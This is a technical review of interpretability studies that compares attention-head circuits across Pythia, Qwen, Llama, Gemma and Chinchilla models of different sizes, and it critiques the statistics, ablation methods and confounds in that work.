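Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training, whatever the size of the model. Models get better at using earlier text at about the same point. The researchers measured this improvement as the difference between the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Removing the induction heads reduced this difference in small models with one to three layers and no MLP blocks. The similar timing across sizes doesn't show how many induction heads a larger model has or how much it relies on them.

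Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the tools of circuit analysis still work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each of its 80 layers has 64 heads and an MLP block, for a total of 5,200 components, so patching each one separately would take thousands of runs. The researchers narrowed the search by first calculating each component's direct effect on the right answer. A single run gives all of these effects, because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions if the final scaling of the residual stream is held fixed. The 45 components they selected (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) are less than 1% of the total but account for 80% of the positive direct effects.

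Direct effects capture only the last step of a circuit. The total effect of one head in layer 24 was much larger than its direct effect, because the heads that pick the answer letter depend on information this head moves to the end of the prompt. The earlier parts of the circuit are less well understood.

The 7B model couldn't pick the right letter, so it has no circuit to compare. When the researchers scored the text of each answer instead, it did somewhat better than chance (32%). It seems that the model could identify some of the right answers but lacked the step that turns an answer into a letter.

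### Four tasks across the Pythia family

Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks that small models can learn. Besides indirect object identification (IOI), they used three tasks:

- In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- In the gendered-pronoun task, it completes "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
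- In subject-verb agreement, it completes "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" (Tigges et al., 2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B at 154 checkpoints. For the 6.9B and 12B models, it measured only behaviour, because finding circuits would have taken too much computation. By the end of training, all the models except Pythia-70M performed about equally well on each task. This makes the circuits easier to compare, since differences between them are unlikely to come from differences in ability.

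Larger models learned the tasks faster only up to a point. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like the 160M model's. Comparing Pythia-160M with Pythia-1.4B would suggest that larger models learn the task faster, but comparing it with Pythia-12B would suggest that size makes little difference.

The types of heads involved in these tasks formed at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads and successor heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Copy-suppression heads formed in the same period, but at varying speeds and with varying strength. Trott's results for previous-token heads fit this pattern.

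The timing may match less closely than it appears to. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, which correspond to about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. If induction heads formed at 1.2 billion tokens in one model and 2 billion in another, both would first appear at the step 1,000 checkpoint. The models also trained on the same dataset with the same batch size, which may have caused their induction heads to form at similar times. The curves also don't show whether larger models have more of this behaviour, because Tigges and colleagues rescaled each model's scores over its own training run.

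The steps of the IOI circuit recurred in all five sizes from 160M to 2.8B. The identified heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each step (the path-patching ratio), and the heads that act directly on the answer accounted for more than 70%. However, Pythia-160M's circuit, unlike those of the larger models, didn't involve duplicate-token heads. Induction heads can supply the same information about the repeated name, so the model can still carry out that step.

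The three larger models have the same types of heads as the 410M model, which makes it less likely that circuits keep adding new types as models grow. A researcher who compared only the 160M and 410M models might have concluded that they do. With one training run per size, we can't tell whether Pythia-160M lacks duplicate-token heads because it is small or because of its random seed.

The heads that fill a role can also change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed stable. If models of two sizes use different heads for the same role, the difference could therefore depend on when training stopped.

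Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow range of simple tasks in one model family, Pythia. They think it very possible that harder tasks would show different trends, because there are more ways to solve them. Their results are good evidence that circuits for simple tasks keep their main steps across Pythia sizes, but they don't show this for circuits in general.

### Do larger models use more components?

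Tigges and colleagues also report that circuits contain more components in larger models. For each task, they averaged the number of components in a model's circuit over all checkpoints and calculated the correlation r between this average and model size. Pythia has six sizes from 70M to 2.8B. If all six enter the calculation, the two-sided p-value (the chance of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if size and count were unrelated) is

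p = 1 − 1.5r + 0.5r³

for a positive r, under the usual assumption of normally distributed data. The correlation has to exceed 0.81 to pass the conventional 5% threshold.

| Task | Correlation | p-value with six models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| IOI | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Only the greater-than task passes. A correlation of 0.72 from six models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97, so it is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one. All four correlations are positive, but they come from the same six models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent sets of models.

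Another problem with the IOI result is that the plot of circuit sizes includes Pythia-70M, which has the fewest components but never learns the task. Tigges and colleagues themselves note that circuits are generally not meaningful when performance is poor. Excluding Pythia-70M would leave five models and raise the cutoff to 0.88.

Even the correlation of 0.90 may only reflect how many components each model has. From smallest to largest, the six models have 54, 156, 408, 144, 408 and 1,056 components, counting heads and MLP blocks. The correlation between component count and parameter count is also 0.90. If a circuit always contained 10% of a model's components, its size would correlate just as strongly with parameter count. The data therefore don't show that circuits take up a larger share of larger models, and for three of the tasks they don't clearly show that circuits gain components either.

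Tigges and colleagues interpret the larger counts as a sign that more heads of the same type share each role. Researchers can't confirm this from the number of components alone, because a circuit could also grow by adding MLP blocks or new types of heads. To test it, they would have to count the heads of one type at each model size.

The circuit components found by EAP-IG were more stable between checkpoints in larger Pythia models, whereas repeated ACDC searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues found less consistent sets of edges in larger models. These results are compatible because they concern different parts of a circuit, found by different methods.

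### Counting induction heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found 3 to 11 induction heads in each of several models with 124 million to about 1 billion active parameters, and concluded that the circuit stays small. The test sequences were 256 random tokens with the pattern A B … A, after which the model should predict B. A head's selectivity is the attention it gives to B divided by the attention it gives to a typical other position. Xu counted heads with a selectivity of at least 50. A head at that threshold gives somewhat under a fifth of its attention to B.

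By this measure, Pythia-410M has 11 induction heads out of 384, while Pythia-1B has 3 out of 128. OLMo 1B has 3 and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE has 4, each out of 256. Xu chose the threshold because removing every head above it eliminated copying in Pythia-410M, and then applied it to the other models. A change of threshold therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two Pythia counts, but the threshold may not suit both models equally well. The table shows Xu's results with other thresholds.

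| Model | Minimum selectivity | Heads removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | None removed | 0 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 100 | 8 | 0.10% |
| Pythia-410M | 50 | 11 | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | None removed | 0 | 4.05% |
| Pythia-1B | 50 | 3 | 0.25% |
| Pythia-1B | 30 | 6 | 0.05% |
| Pythia-1B | 10 | 11 | 0% |

If the circuit is the set of heads whose removal brings accuracy to zero, it has 11 heads in both models, which is 2.9% of the heads in Pythia-410M and 8.6% in Pythia-1B. This criterion is also fragile. Removing 6 heads from Pythia-1B leaves an accuracy of 0.05%, or one correct answer in 2,000 sequences, so a single sequence determines whether the count is 6 or 11. The apparent drop from 11 heads to 3 mostly reflects lower selectivity in Pythia-1B's heads, not a circuit that needs only a quarter as many.

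The intact models also do badly on this test. Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B predict B less than 5% of the time, perhaps because one earlier pair among random tokens is weak evidence that the pattern will repeat. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated five words instead, every model from Pythia-160M up was at least 92.9% accurate. Xu's counts may therefore not apply when copying is easier.

Because accuracy starts so low, removing other heads can have erratic effects. Xu removed nine random sets of heads from Pythia-1B, each matched by layer to the 11 induction heads. Accuracy afterwards ranged from 0.65% to 36%, so some of the removed heads may normally suppress copying. No random set brought accuracy to zero, which supports the claim that the induction heads matter, but a change of a few percentage points on this test is hard to interpret.

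Other evidence suggests that larger Pythia models do have more induction heads. Venkatesh found one dominant head in Pythia-160M and a growing number of high-scoring heads in the 1.4B and 6.9B models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 25 induction heads in Pythia-1.4B, which is consistent with this. These counts come from different tests, so one can't combine them with Xu's into a single trend.

Xu's experiments with a smaller model show how much the number of important heads can vary without any change in model size. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the seed, and tested whether it could retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. The method identified between 4 and 6 important heads in each run. In five runs, these heads were all in the last three of the model's eight layers. In the other run, they were all in the first layer.

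The method may also have missed some important heads. In one run, removing the 4 heads it had selected reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing 4 first-layer heads that had been important under a different seed reduced accuracy to 25%. Xu didn't report a control with random first-layer heads for this run, but the result suggests that the true circuit could be about twice as large as the method's count.

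Xu also claims that a constant 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models from 124M to 410M. The constancy is largely a result of the procedure. Xu ranked the heads, took the top 30 of 144 in the smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in Pythia-410M, and checked how many fit a known type. Both cutoffs select 20.8% of the heads, so the result couldn't be higher than that, and most of the selected heads did fit a type. A second method, which counted heads whose induction score exceeded a noise level, gave about 18% for Pythia-160M and 410M but 26% for Pythia-1B.

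### When a familiar type of head matters less

Larger models may rely less on induction heads for some purposes, even if these heads appear at every size. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of a task that the model infers from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word.

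To identify function-vector heads, the researchers averaged a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted this average into prompts where the examples had shuffled answers. The score is the increase in the model's prediction of the right answer:

score = prediction with the average inserted − prediction without it

They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with those that scored highest as either induction or function-vector heads, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, and the gap grew with model size. In Pythia-70M, removing either type had a similar effect.

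Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused substantial damage.

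The second test may exaggerate the effect of size, because 2% is about one head in Pythia-70M and about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. Sparing 20 heads may preserve performance on the task much better than sparing one. But the gap also grew with size in the original test, which spared no heads, so the number of spared heads can't be the only explanation.

The result also depends on what counts as in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap in importance shrank as the models grew. The two studies are compatible because induction heads can help a model predict ordinary text without being the main way it learns a task from examples.

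### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Most of the evidence so far comes from Pythia. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, four of them from the Qwen family. The models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and all were at least 98% accurate. The researchers swapped the two numbers to create a corrupted prompt, then patched in one head at a time from the clean prompt. An effect of 1 means the head fully restored the clean answer's advantage, and 0 means it changed nothing.

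| Model | Relative depth of top head | Effect of top head | Effect of next head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads write the answer to the comparison into the residual stream. To test this, they plotted the models' activations along the two directions of greatest variance. In the Qwen models, the activations for "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed before the top head's layer and separate after it. In Llama and Gemma, the activations began to separate several layers before the top head, so that head probably passes on or strengthens an answer the model has already computed.

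The patching results separate the families less clearly. Bhardia and colleagues describe the computation in both Llama and Gemma as spread across many heads. This fits Gemma, where the top two heads have similarly small effects. But Llama's top head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. The evidence for a different circuit in Llama therefore comes mainly from the plots. These show only two directions, so the answer could already be present in the Qwen models along a direction that varies less.

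The Qwen circuits are also more clearly alike at the end than earlier on. The strongest connection into the top head had an effect of 0.25 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers list connections to head 6 of layer 22, although the top head is head 5. They also describe separate branches for "Yes" and "No", but their detailed evidence for these comes from the two smallest models.

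These four Qwen models come from two generations, so they don't form a single series of sizes. The top head's effect stayed about the same from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, but fell by about 40% from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama and Gemma models were further trained to follow instructions, which could also contribute to the difference between families.

Circuits in models of similar size can differ greatly between families. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between a living and a non-living noun in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a word like "storm". An 85% faithful circuit needed 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B but between 7% and 13% in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small. The Gemma and Llama results suggest that model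 family, rather than size, could explain the difference between GPT-2 small and Qwen 3 4B. Comparing only those two models would therefore not be enough to show that the circuit takes up a smaller share of larger models.

### Mechanisms that small models may lack

Studies that choose tasks every model can do are more likely to find shared circuits, because a small model can't have a working circuit for something it can't do. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead studies an ability that develops as models grow. It traces circuits of features (directions that represent particular pieces of information) in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and looks for features that represent a word the model will produce later.

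They distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, the feature causes the model to produce the planned word. In backward planning, the feature also influences the words that lead up to the planned word. Both improved with model size, but forward planning improved first. Even in the 14B model, planning several tokens ahead was rare. Comparing a small and a large Qwen3 model could therefore reveal a mechanism in the larger one that the smaller one barely has, as with Chinchilla's ability to choose an answer letter.

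Extrapolating from small models to much larger ones is risky because the studies that found the same steps at several sizes mostly used easy tasks and models below 10 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that open circuit research above 8 billion parameters is rare. Feature-level work is even rarer, partly because few large models have openly available transcoders, the sparse dictionaries that researchers use in place of MLP blocks to trace features.

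### Results by study

The table includes studies with three or more sizes, along with the Chinchilla study. "Level of match" is what the researchers compared between models.

| Study | Sizes | Tasks | Level of match | What persisted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Many, from one-layer models up | Copying, use of earlier text | Head type and timing | Induction heads form at a similar point in training | Causal evidence is weaker for large models |
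| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 1B, 7B, 70B | Multiple choice | Behaviour only | The tools still worked at 70B | Only the 70B model could pick the right letter |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 2.8B; behaviour to 12B | IOI, greater-than, pronouns, agreement | Head types, steps, component counts | Timing of head types; main IOI steps | Duplicate-token heads absent at 160M; counts may grow |
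| Trott | Pythia 14M to 410M | Attention to previous token | Attention pattern and timing | Similar development at every size | Larger models start earlier and peak higher |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 models, 70M to 7B | Learning from examples | Head type and causal effect | Both head types appear | Function-vector heads matter more in larger models |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 1.4B | Copying, agreement | Circuit size and overlap within each model | Circuits work across word frequencies | Repeated searches agree less in larger models |
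| Xu | 51M to 1B active parameters | Copying, code-word retrieval | Attention pattern and causal effect | A small set of heads is necessary | Number, selectivity and location of heads |
| Bhardia and colleagues | 1.7B to 9B, three families | Comparing numbers | Causal effect and representation | One or two main heads in Qwen | Earlier answers in Llama and Gemma |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3 up to 14B | Planning a later word | Features and causal effect | Planning features in some models | Planning improves with size but stays limited |

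## Other differences between small and large models

Besides having more parameters, a larger model usually has more attention heads than a smaller one and performs the task better. If it comes from another model family, its attention mechanism and training data may also differ. A factor that varies along with size is a confound, because the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of size.

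### What changes along with parameter count

| What differs | Example | How it can change the measured circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and number of heads | Pythia-160M has 144 heads and Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 | Ten heads are 7% of the first model and 1% of the second |
| Type of attention | Heads in Qwen2.5 share keys and values, but heads in Pythia don't | One ablation may disable several heads |
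| Training tokens per parameter | 300 billion tokens are about 1,900 per parameter for Pythia-160M and 43 for Pythia-6.9B | Heads can change roles late in training |
| Data and tokenizer | Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in both | A fact may be common in one dataset and rare in the other |
| Competence at the task | Pythia-70M copies far less accurately than the larger Pythia models | A weak model has little performance for an ablation to destroy |
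| Examples the model gets right | Pythia-160M knows 91 facts on one test and Pythia-6.9B knows 357 | The larger model's circuit has to cover harder examples |

All Pythia models have the same training data, tokenizer and type of attention, so these can't explain a difference between sizes, but the other properties in the table could.

A difference in competence between a small and a large model is a confound if a researcher wants to know whether size changes how models implement the same skill. If the researcher instead wants to know how a larger model does a task, holding skill constant would hide some of the effect of size, since larger models are better at many tasks partly because they are larger.

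### Grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. *GQA* (2023), the paper in which Ainslie and colleagues introduced grouped-query attention, describes a compromise between this and multi-query attention, where all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but the heads form groups that share keys and values. The output of query head i is

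output of head i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, with g = ⌊i / r⌋

Here d is the number of dimensions per head, r is the number of query heads in a group, and g is the group's index. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use the first key-value head, and query heads 6 to 11 use the second. Sharing key-value heads saves memory because a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text.

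Query heads in a group can still attend to different tokens and write different information to the residual stream, because each has its own queries and its own part of the layer's output matrix. A researcher can therefore disable one query head by zeroing its output just before that matrix. Zeroing a value head disables all six query heads that use it.

Where an ablation is applied matters even in models without groups. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared two methods in GPT-2 small, zeroing a head's output before the output matrix and zeroing a slice of the same width after it. The second method, which Huang found in existing code, is a mistake because the matrix has already mixed the heads together. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.06 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

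### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention is a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated a circuit is. The study compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. For the IOI task, Venkatesh scored each head by how much ablating it reduced the logit difference on 20 sentences, then removed heads in order of importance on 500 sentences. For the induction task, Venkatesh used 200 sequences of random tokens with the pattern A B … A and ranked heads by their attention to B. The third task was factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital of France is".

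The table gives heads-to-80%, the number of ablations needed to destroy 80% of performance. "Known facts" are those the model gets right, and "shared facts" are those all three models in its family get right.

| Model | Query heads | IOI | Induction | Known facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | >20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
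| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 counts are lower on every task, and Qwen2.5-7B needs fewer ablations than Pythia-1.4B. Venkatesh attributes this to shared key-value heads, each of which creates a bottleneck because all the query heads in its group depend on it.

### Is grouped-query attention the cause?

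The study has only one family with each type of attention, so any other difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 could explain the results equally well. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The prompts for factual recall also differed, with the Pythia models completing sentences and the Qwen2.5 models answering questions.

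Evidence from other model families suggests that grouped-query attention alone isn't enough to concentrate a circuit. Punzo and colleagues' circuit for living and non-living nouns took up a far smaller share of the graph in Qwen 3 4B than in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, though all three use grouped-query attention. Bhardia and colleagues found that the top head for comparing numbers was much weaker in Gemma 2 9B, which also uses grouped-query attention, than in the Qwen models. The concentration may therefore have more to do with Qwen than with this type of attention.

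Multi-head models, which don't share keys and values between heads, can also have concentrated circuits. In Xu's copying test, removing 3 heads from Pythia 1B eliminated 94% of its accuracy, and removing 2 from OLMo 1B eliminated 95%. These counts aren't directly comparable with Venkatesh's 22 heads for Pythia-1.4B, because both of Xu's models did badly on the test even when intact, and Xu measured accuracy while Venkatesh measured loss. But they do show that the choice of measure could account for a large difference.

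#### One ablation may remove seven heads

Venkatesh's counts may not use the same unit in both families. Venkatesh writes that ablating one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables all the query heads that share it, which is six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. The IOI rankings fit this description. In each Qwen2.5 model, the top five heads are neighbours in a single group, as one would expect if all the heads in a group scored about the same.

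If each ablation did remove a whole group, we can convert the counts into numbers of query heads. The induction counts give only a range because several of the ranked heads may belong to the same group. At least two groups must be involved, since removing the first wasn't enough.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | >20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 |
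| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 12–36 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 14–42 | 7 |

When circuit size is counted in heads, the Qwen2.5 circuits are no longer smaller than Pythia's on IOI, and the induction results don't clearly favour either family. Qwen2.5's circuits are still clearly smaller on factual recall, except in the comparison with Pythia-6.9B on the facts that model knows. Some heads in a disabled group may not matter, so these counts are upper limits on the number of heads needed. To settle whether Qwen2.5 needs fewer heads, a researcher could ablate single query heads in Qwen2.5, or remove groups of six or seven heads from the same layer in Pythia.

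*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) dealt with a similar problem, since some of its models had no heads of the type under study and others had two or more. The study intervened on the attention of every head in every model, because removing only the relevant heads would have compared the models on an "unequal footing".

#### Damage in the first layer may be general

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same head in layer 0 (the first layer) is the most important for both IOI and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for these tasks are also in layer 0 and share a key-value head. IOI requires finding the name that occurs only once, which has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so these heads probably do something that most tasks require. If so, removing them would damage the whole model rather than break a circuit for one task.

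The induction results fit this explanation. For that task, Venkatesh ranked heads by what they attend to rather than by how much damage their removal causes, so a head with only a general effect wouldn't rank highly. The leading induction heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are in the middle layers, and breaking the task takes 6 ablations instead of 1.

As a control on IOI, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which caused no damage. The original ablation could still have caused general damage, because the first layer may be more fragile than the middle ones. Better controls would be to remove the other key-value heads in layer 0 and to measure how much the original ablation harms predictions on unrelated text.

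Huang's experiments on GPT-2 small show why both controls are necessary. Huang ranked heads by how much removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word in a copying task. Four of the top five were in the first two layers. On new examples, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. But it also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to arithmetic questions by about 0.27. The extra damage to copying wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.08), and the evidence was weaker with more examples (p = 0.27). Heads can therefore matter more than others in their layer without belonging to a circuit for the task. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads affected copying more specifically.

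Another architectural difference could make layer 0 more important in Qwen2.5. Its first MLP block receives the output of the first attention heads, so removing those heads also changes the MLP block's input, which could add to the damage. This doesn't happen in Pythia, which runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but if it's right, the first layer should be fragile even without shared keys and values.

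#### Weak performance and conflicting numbers

The Pythia models barely do the IOI task in Venkatesh's setup. Before any ablation, their logit differences were 0.29, 0.41 and 0.55, from the smallest model to the largest. If a model had to choose between the two names, a difference of 0.29 would mean a 57% chance of picking the right one, and 0.55 would mean 63%. Xu measured 4.00 for Pythia 1B on the same task with different sentences, which would mean 98%. Ablation had so little performance to remove in Venkatesh's setup that the Pythia counts of 5, 2 and 3 aren't good estimates of the size of a working circuit.

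The paper also gives conflicting numbers for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Venkatesh writes in the text that breaking the circuit takes eight ablations, but the results table lists one. Other results make eight seem more plausible. Removing every head in layer 0 lowered accuracy by 36%, to 0.345, so the intact model's accuracy was about 0.54. Removing every head in layers 0 and 4 left 12.7% accuracy, a drop of only 77% if it is on the same scale. A single ablation in layer 4, where the top head is, therefore probably didn't lower accuracy by 80%.

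The conflict matters because Venkatesh claims that factual recall in Qwen2.5 undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B. If the count is one at every size, only the location of the top head changes. If it is eight in the smallest model, the count does drop, but with one model below the supposed transition and two above it, we can't tell whether the drop is abrupt or gradual.

Venkatesh's paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It gives the range of Pythia counts across all three tasks as 4 to 135, although the IOI counts range from 2 to 5. It attributes the 97% drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing a single key-value head in one place and to removing all of layer 0 in another.

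The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists Venkatesh's preprint, but the listing doesn't show whether it is a main-conference or workshop paper, so it isn't evidence of full peer review. The results are good evidence that Qwen2.5 and Pythia respond differently to these ablations, but weak evidence that grouped-query attention is the reason.

A method from *GQA* could provide a more direct test. Ainslie and colleagues convert a trained multi-head model by averaging its heads' key and value matrices, then train it a little longer so that it adapts. A researcher could convert a Pythia model this way, averaging within groups of heads, and train an unconverted copy for the same number of extra tokens. The two models would share almost all of their training history, so a difference between their circuits would be much easier to attribute to the type of attention.

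### The examples each model gets right

Researchers usually study a circuit on examples that the model gets right, because a wrong answer gives little information about how the model produces right ones. But a larger model gets more examples right, so the circuits found in a small and a large model may come from different sets of examples.

In Venkatesh's factual-recall data, whether heads-to-80% rises or falls from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B depends on which facts the researcher uses. Of 493 facts, Pythia-160M knows 91, Pythia-1.4B knows 265 and Pythia-6.9B knows 357. On the facts each model knows, heads-to-80% falls from 135 to 36 to 4, so the circuit seems to become far more concentrated with size. On the 84 facts that all three know, it falls from 135 to 50 and then rises to 93.

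The 84 shared facts are 92% of the facts Pythia-160M recalls but only 24% of those Pythia-6.9B recalls. The smallest model's count therefore could hardly have changed, while the largest model's count of 4 mostly reflects the 273 other facts.

The two sets also differ in difficulty. Pythia-6.9B's average logit gap is 0.65 on the facts it knows and 1.10 on the shared ones. A larger gap should take more ablations to close, even if the model uses the same heads for both sets. But if every ablation reduced the gap by the same amount, the larger gap would raise the count by only about 70%, from 4 to 7, far short of 93. The most important head also changes, from one in layer 4 to one in layer 16, so the model may rely on different heads for the two sets.

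The known facts show how a model recalls everything it can, while the shared facts allow a comparison on the same questions, so neither set gives the one correct count. But the shared facts are limited to those the smallest model could learn, so they may be unusually common or easy. A larger model might store them more redundantly than other facts, which would make its circuits look more spread out in this comparison than they usually are.

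The count for Pythia-160M has another problem. The model has 144 heads, so a count of 135 means that 94% of them had to be removed before accuracy fell by 80%, and a set that large can hardly be called a circuit. The important computation may happen in the MLP blocks, or the ranking may have put the important heads near the end.

The Qwen2.5 counts are 1 on both sets of facts, and Venkatesh concludes from this that circuits in models with grouped-query attention are more stable. But all three Qwen2.5 models share 230 facts, which make up 70% to 86% of each model's total. Their two sets of facts are much more alike than those of the larger Pythia models, so we would expect more stable results whatever the type of attention. General damage from removing layer 0 heads would also look the same on any set of facts.

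### Pooling circuits from different models

Some studies combine circuits from several models and look for patterns across all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues used their copying circuits, from five Pythia models and five word-frequency conditions, to show how this can mislead. They first calculated how much of the variation in a measurement depends on which model the circuit came from:

variance share = variation between the models' averages / total variation

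The choice of model accounts for 92.3% of the variance in measures of how well the circuits work, such as accuracy, and word frequency accounts for 3.4%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the 92.3% to "model scale", but the calculation treats the five models as unordered categories, so it would give the same result if accuracy rose and fell at random from one size to the next. The choice of model also accounts for 99.5% of the variance in the share of the graph that a circuit contains, even though this share falls at each step up to Pythia-410M and then doubles from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B.

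The researchers note that graph shape, competence and redundancy vary along with model size, and that five models aren't enough to separate their effects. They think competence is probably the main cause of the differences, because the circuits of Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B work similarly despite the difference in parameters. This is evidence against parameter count as the cause, but the two models have similar graph sizes and similar accuracy, so comparing them can't separate graph size from competence. Pythia-410M is more useful for that, because its graph has seven times as many edges as Pythia-160M's but its circuits are about as accurate.

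The circuits' average accuracies support the same explanation. They are 0.42 for Pythia-70M and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the other four models. Leaving out Pythia-70M would remove about 98% of the variance between the models' averages. The apparent effect of scale therefore comes mostly from Pythia-70M, which, unlike the other four, can't do the task well.

#### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in any single model. The table shows the averages of two properties of the copying circuits, sorted by the first property.

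| Model | Share of the graph in the circuit | Share of the circuit found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 73.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 50.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 38.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 36.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 27.2% |

Both columns fall in the same order. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled the circuits from all five models, the rank correlation between how much of the graph a circuit contains and how consistent it is across conditions was 0.96. But the correlation within each model averaged 0.01, so knowing which of a model's circuits is larger barely helps predict which is more consistent.

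This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make up the data. Here, each model's circuits form a cluster, and the pooled correlation mostly reflects the positions of the clusters. Suppose there are k models with equal numbers of circuits, their clusters don't overlap, and the models have the same order on both properties. If the properties are unrelated within every model, the pooled rank correlation will still be about

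1 − 1/k²

This is 0.96 for five models, exactly the reported value, and 0.75 for two. A researcher who pools circuits from a small and a large model will therefore find a strong correlation between almost any two properties that clearly differ from one model to the other.

The average of 0.01 doesn't prove that the properties are unrelated within a model. The circuits of one model differ little in size, so noise could hide a weak relationship. Some relationships also remain when each model is analyzed separately. For example, the correlation between a circuit's number of heads and number of edges is 0.98 in the pooled data and 0.58 within models.

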